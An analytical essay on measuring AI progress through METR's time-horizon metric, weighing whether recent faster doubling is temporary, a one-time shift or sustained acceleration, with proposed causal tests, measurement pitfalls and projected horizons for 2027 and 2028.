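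Individual tasks also affect the measured horizon more when a suite has few of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a company could lengthen its models' measured horizons by training on contests of this kind. Such a jump would be weak evidence of progress on other software work.

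### Tests of the cause

Tests of the causes could show what produced a bend in the trend and whether it will last, which even a clear bend would not show by itself. Some of these tests might produce results before the trend is clear. The 1.7 and 3.3 in the second row assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Measurement | Temporary speed-up | One-time shift | Sustained acceleration |
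|---|---|---|---|
| Growth once RL's share of compute stops rising | doubling time returns to about 7 months | stays near 3.6 months | keeps shrinking |
| Horizon doublings per tenfold increase in effective compute | fall back to about 1.7 | stay near 3.3 | rise, or stay level while effective compute grows ever faster |
| Growth in domains without RL training | no speed-up | no speed-up, if RL was the cause | speeds up, probably later than coding |
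| A lab's progress as AI does more of its research | no clear link | no clear link | speeds up as AI's share rises |
| Gain from a new base model given the same RL | about what a generation of pretraining gave before 2024 | larger, but similar each generation | larger each generation |

The first test is the most direct, but it requires knowing RL's share of training compute, which companies keep secret. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and that prediction would be clearly falsifiable if OpenAI or Anthropic published the share at two dates a year apart.

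For the second test, researchers need to measure the growth of effective compute separately from the number of time-horizon doublings it produces. Kokotajlo's argument that longer tasks need fewer new skills implies that the same increase in effective compute will produce more doublings over time, whereas the research feedback loop implies that effective compute itself will grow faster. Researchers also have to measure algorithmic efficiency on something other than METR's tasks, or the comparison is circular.

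Better data on efficiency may be more useful than any other single measurement. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli models an acceleration that sustains itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of researchers. This requires AI to keep taking over more research tasks and to keep producing more research per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. In both cases, doubling cumulative research effort must more than double the improvement.

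Tadepalli's estimate for the first requirement is 3.45 doublings (95% interval 0.60–8.22), well above the threshold of one. For the second it is 1.07 (0.45–2.52), close to the threshold. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations, including none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. A company could narrow the range by publishing how much less compute it needs to reach a fixed score than it did a year earlier. Even an accurate rate wouldn't settle whether acceleration would sustain itself, because the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

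The third test needs domains that RL has not reached, and it depends on whether and when growth in those domains changed pace. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter. Companies are extending RL to office work and other new areas, so the comparison group keeps shrinking. Better pretraining can also raise horizons in every domain at once without any feedback.

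Data for the fourth test are starting to appear. OpenAI's November report covers researchers' use of agents, its cost relative to human labour, and outputs such as experiments and the company's own version of the ECI. According to Udinmwen, individual researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. But researchers use better models more, so AI's share of the work and the pace of progress would rise together even if AI contributed nothing to progress. Timing helps to distinguish AI use speeding up progress from progress increasing AI use, because research done with today's agents should mostly improve later models. Randomly limiting some teams' access to agents would be a much stronger test, though a company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to it.

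For the fifth test, a developer would apply last year's RL to both last year's base model and this year's. If the horizon was 5 hours with the old base and 20 with the new one, the new base would account for two doublings. Repeating this with this year's RL would show whether RL raises the horizon more on a better base. OpenAI's models from o1 to the GPT-5 series came close to half of this experiment, with more RL on what was reportedly the same base. Researchers with open models can run the full experiment on a small scale, but the result may not hold for the largest models.

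Kokotajlo's argument can be tested by measuring when agents fail during long projects. If a two-month project requires few skills that a one-month project doesn't, an agent that can do the first half should rarely fail in the second. METR's standard results can't show whether this is true, because agents attempt each task at only one length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually is in METR's data, the same curve of success rate against task length could come from agents whose risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as they work.

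Repeated attempts are more informative because they can show how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, the task length at which two attempts both succeed half the time is half the ordinary horizon. A smaller drop suggests that the risk rises during a task, and a larger drop suggests that it falls. This works only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested that assumption by giving two open models the same synthetic task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. But much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, and the tasks look little like software projects, so this is weak evidence that doubling a task's length adds more difficulty than Kokotajlo's argument assumes. Repeating the experiment with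 real one-week and two-week projects would provide much better evidence.

### Why horizons of weeks or months are hard to measure

Human baselines become very expensive at these lengths. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks takes 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that costs about $1.7 million, and the cost doubles if half of the attempts fail.

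It is also unclear what a month-long task should include. Most projects of that length involve colleagues and feedback from a manager, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the supervision a person would get. This can't be answered from METR's data, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person. Two reasonable suites of month-long tasks could therefore show different trends.

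A task suite can't reliably measure time horizons once models pass nearly everything in it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by February 2026, METR's staff were calling the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". METR's progress report for that month notes that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). If a new suite's longest tasks are eight times as long as the best model's horizon, the horizon will reach that length after three doublings, or about 11 months at the current rate. If growth accelerates, METR will have to replace its suite more often, and each replacement makes acceleration harder to measure.

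Outsiders also see models late. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. At the current rate, time horizons go through about 0.4 doublings in that time. A constant delay doesn't change the measured growth rate. But if the delay lengthened steadily from nothing to six months over two years, a true doubling time of 3.6 months would appear to be 4.8 months. If a company then released a model it had held back for a long time, the trend would show a one-time jump in level.

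These gaps can be small. dprkay points out that two unreleased models in METR's Anthropic data share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index, or about three weeks of progress.

The choice of models adds another distortion. METR fits its trend to the models that set records, and a model is more likely to set one when measurement error inflates its result. If METR tests five equally good models, each with an independent error of half a doubling, the best result will on average be about 50% too high. Testing more models in each generation than in the last would therefore make growth look faster. METR could avoid this by deciding in advance which models count, such as the largest release from each of three companies.

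### Substitutes for longer tasks

Developer-productivity studies measure how much faster people work with AI, which is closer to what the feedback argument depends on. Researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI and compare the times. One METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks the true figure is higher, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. That bias gets worse as AI improves, so it could hide an acceleration. A series of such studies could show whether the benefit is growing exponentially or faster, but it would not measure how much the extra work improves the next model.

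Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the small sample and the coarse questions and their framing, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Asking the same people the same questions again would at least remove any constant bias from the measured change.

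Counts of work done can mislead too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks. Readers discussing an analysis by Kwa gave an example. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace or shorten the other half, even instant coding would only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code, like the one Anthropic reported, must therefore mean that researchers write more code per project. Some of the extra code may replace other work, and some may test ideas that nobody would have bothered with before.

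Revenue is hard to fake and reflects every kind of work that customers pay for. But it depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips as well as capability, and it responds with a delay. Because of the shift in market share that Todd describes, only combined revenue growth well above tenfold a year would show that a company had sped up. Even that would be more direct evidence of faster adoption than of faster research.

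The ECI needs no human baselines, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models pass the old ones. It also covers more models than METR does, which makes a change of pace easier to detect. The index is therefore a good early warning of a change, but it is a poor guide to the size of the change because a point on it has no fixed meaning, as Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

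Evaluations inside AI companies are the best substitute for causal tests, because evaluators there can see unreleased models, compute budgets and how much research AI does. They could carry out most of the comparisons in the table above, but they are more limited in what they can publish. METR had the right to say whether its findings at Anthropic depended on redacted evidence, but readers still can't judge that evidence. Anthropic could also review and edit the separate summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR approved it.

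Naam wants companies to compete to publish more of these data. A company could set its October 2026 values to 100 and, every six months, report its RL compute, total training compute, research compute and internal capability score relative to that baseline. Outsiders could then run several of the tests without learning how large any budget was.

### Results to watch for in 2027 and 2028

The table projects three paths from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, based on Faisal's report of a one-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra. In the first, the fast phase ends immediately. In the third, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

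| | Temporary speed-up | One-time shift | Sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best horizon, December 2027 | 145 hours | 490 hours | 760 hours |
| Best horizon, June 2028 | 260 hours | 1,600 hours | 5,600 hours |
| Best horizon, December 2028 | 480 hours | 4,900 hours | 98,000 hours |
| Doubling time during 2027 | 7 months | 3.6 months | 3.0 months |
| Doubling time during 2028 | 7 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 months |

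The 2027 results will mostly test whether growth has slowed. Assuming an error of half a doubling in both the starting horizon and the later one, a horizon of 150 hours in December 2027 would be about 18 times as likely if growth had returned to the old trend as if it had continued at the current rate. A horizon of 500 hours would favour the current rate over the old trend by about 24 to 1. But it would favour a one-time shift over sustained acceleration by only 1.4 to 1, and even 1,000 hours would favour acceleration by only 2.5 to 1.

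A horizon of 5,600 hours by June 2028 would favour acceleration over a one-time shift by about 30 to 1. But 5,600 hours is almost three years of human work, and METR may have no way to measure a horizon that long. These ratios also assume that estimated human times are as reliable as measured ones, so they overstate the strength of the evidence from the longest tasks.

A doubling time of six months or more during 2027, across at least six leading models on one suite, would be evidence that the speed-up was temporary. This inference depends on training compute still growing at its usual pace, because a chip shortage would slow horizon growth regardless of RL's effect. If a slowdown begins only in late 2027, the December horizon could still be close to 490 hours, and the doubling time in 2028 would be better evidence.

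Doubling times between about 3 and 4.5 months in both years would support a one-time shift, especially if a company disclosed that RL's share of compute had stopped rising. Anthropic's index offers a second check. dprkay puts the index's recent trend at 29 points a year, and METR's ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the index kept rising at near 29 points a year through 2028, that would suggest that Anthropic's own speed-up was also a one-time shift.

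A doubling time below three months in 2027 and below two months in 2028 would suggest sustained acceleration. So would a pace on Anthropic's index approaching 58 points a year, double the recent pace. The evidence would be much stronger if several companies sped up while growth in training compute did not. An announcement from Anthropic about its current pace wouldn't be enough. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, but a single doubling also fits a one-time shift.

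OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could help test the feedback loop. If it succeeds and its models improve no faster over the following year than before, despite a normal supply of compute, that would be strong evidence against a self-sustaining loop.

OpenAI's real research tasks can show whether any of this extends to messier work. The 50% horizon calculated earlier for these tasks was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026. By October 2027, on the same mix of requests, it would be about 7 hours if the doubling time were seven months, 12 hours if it were the recent five months, and 22 hours if it were METR's 3.6 months.
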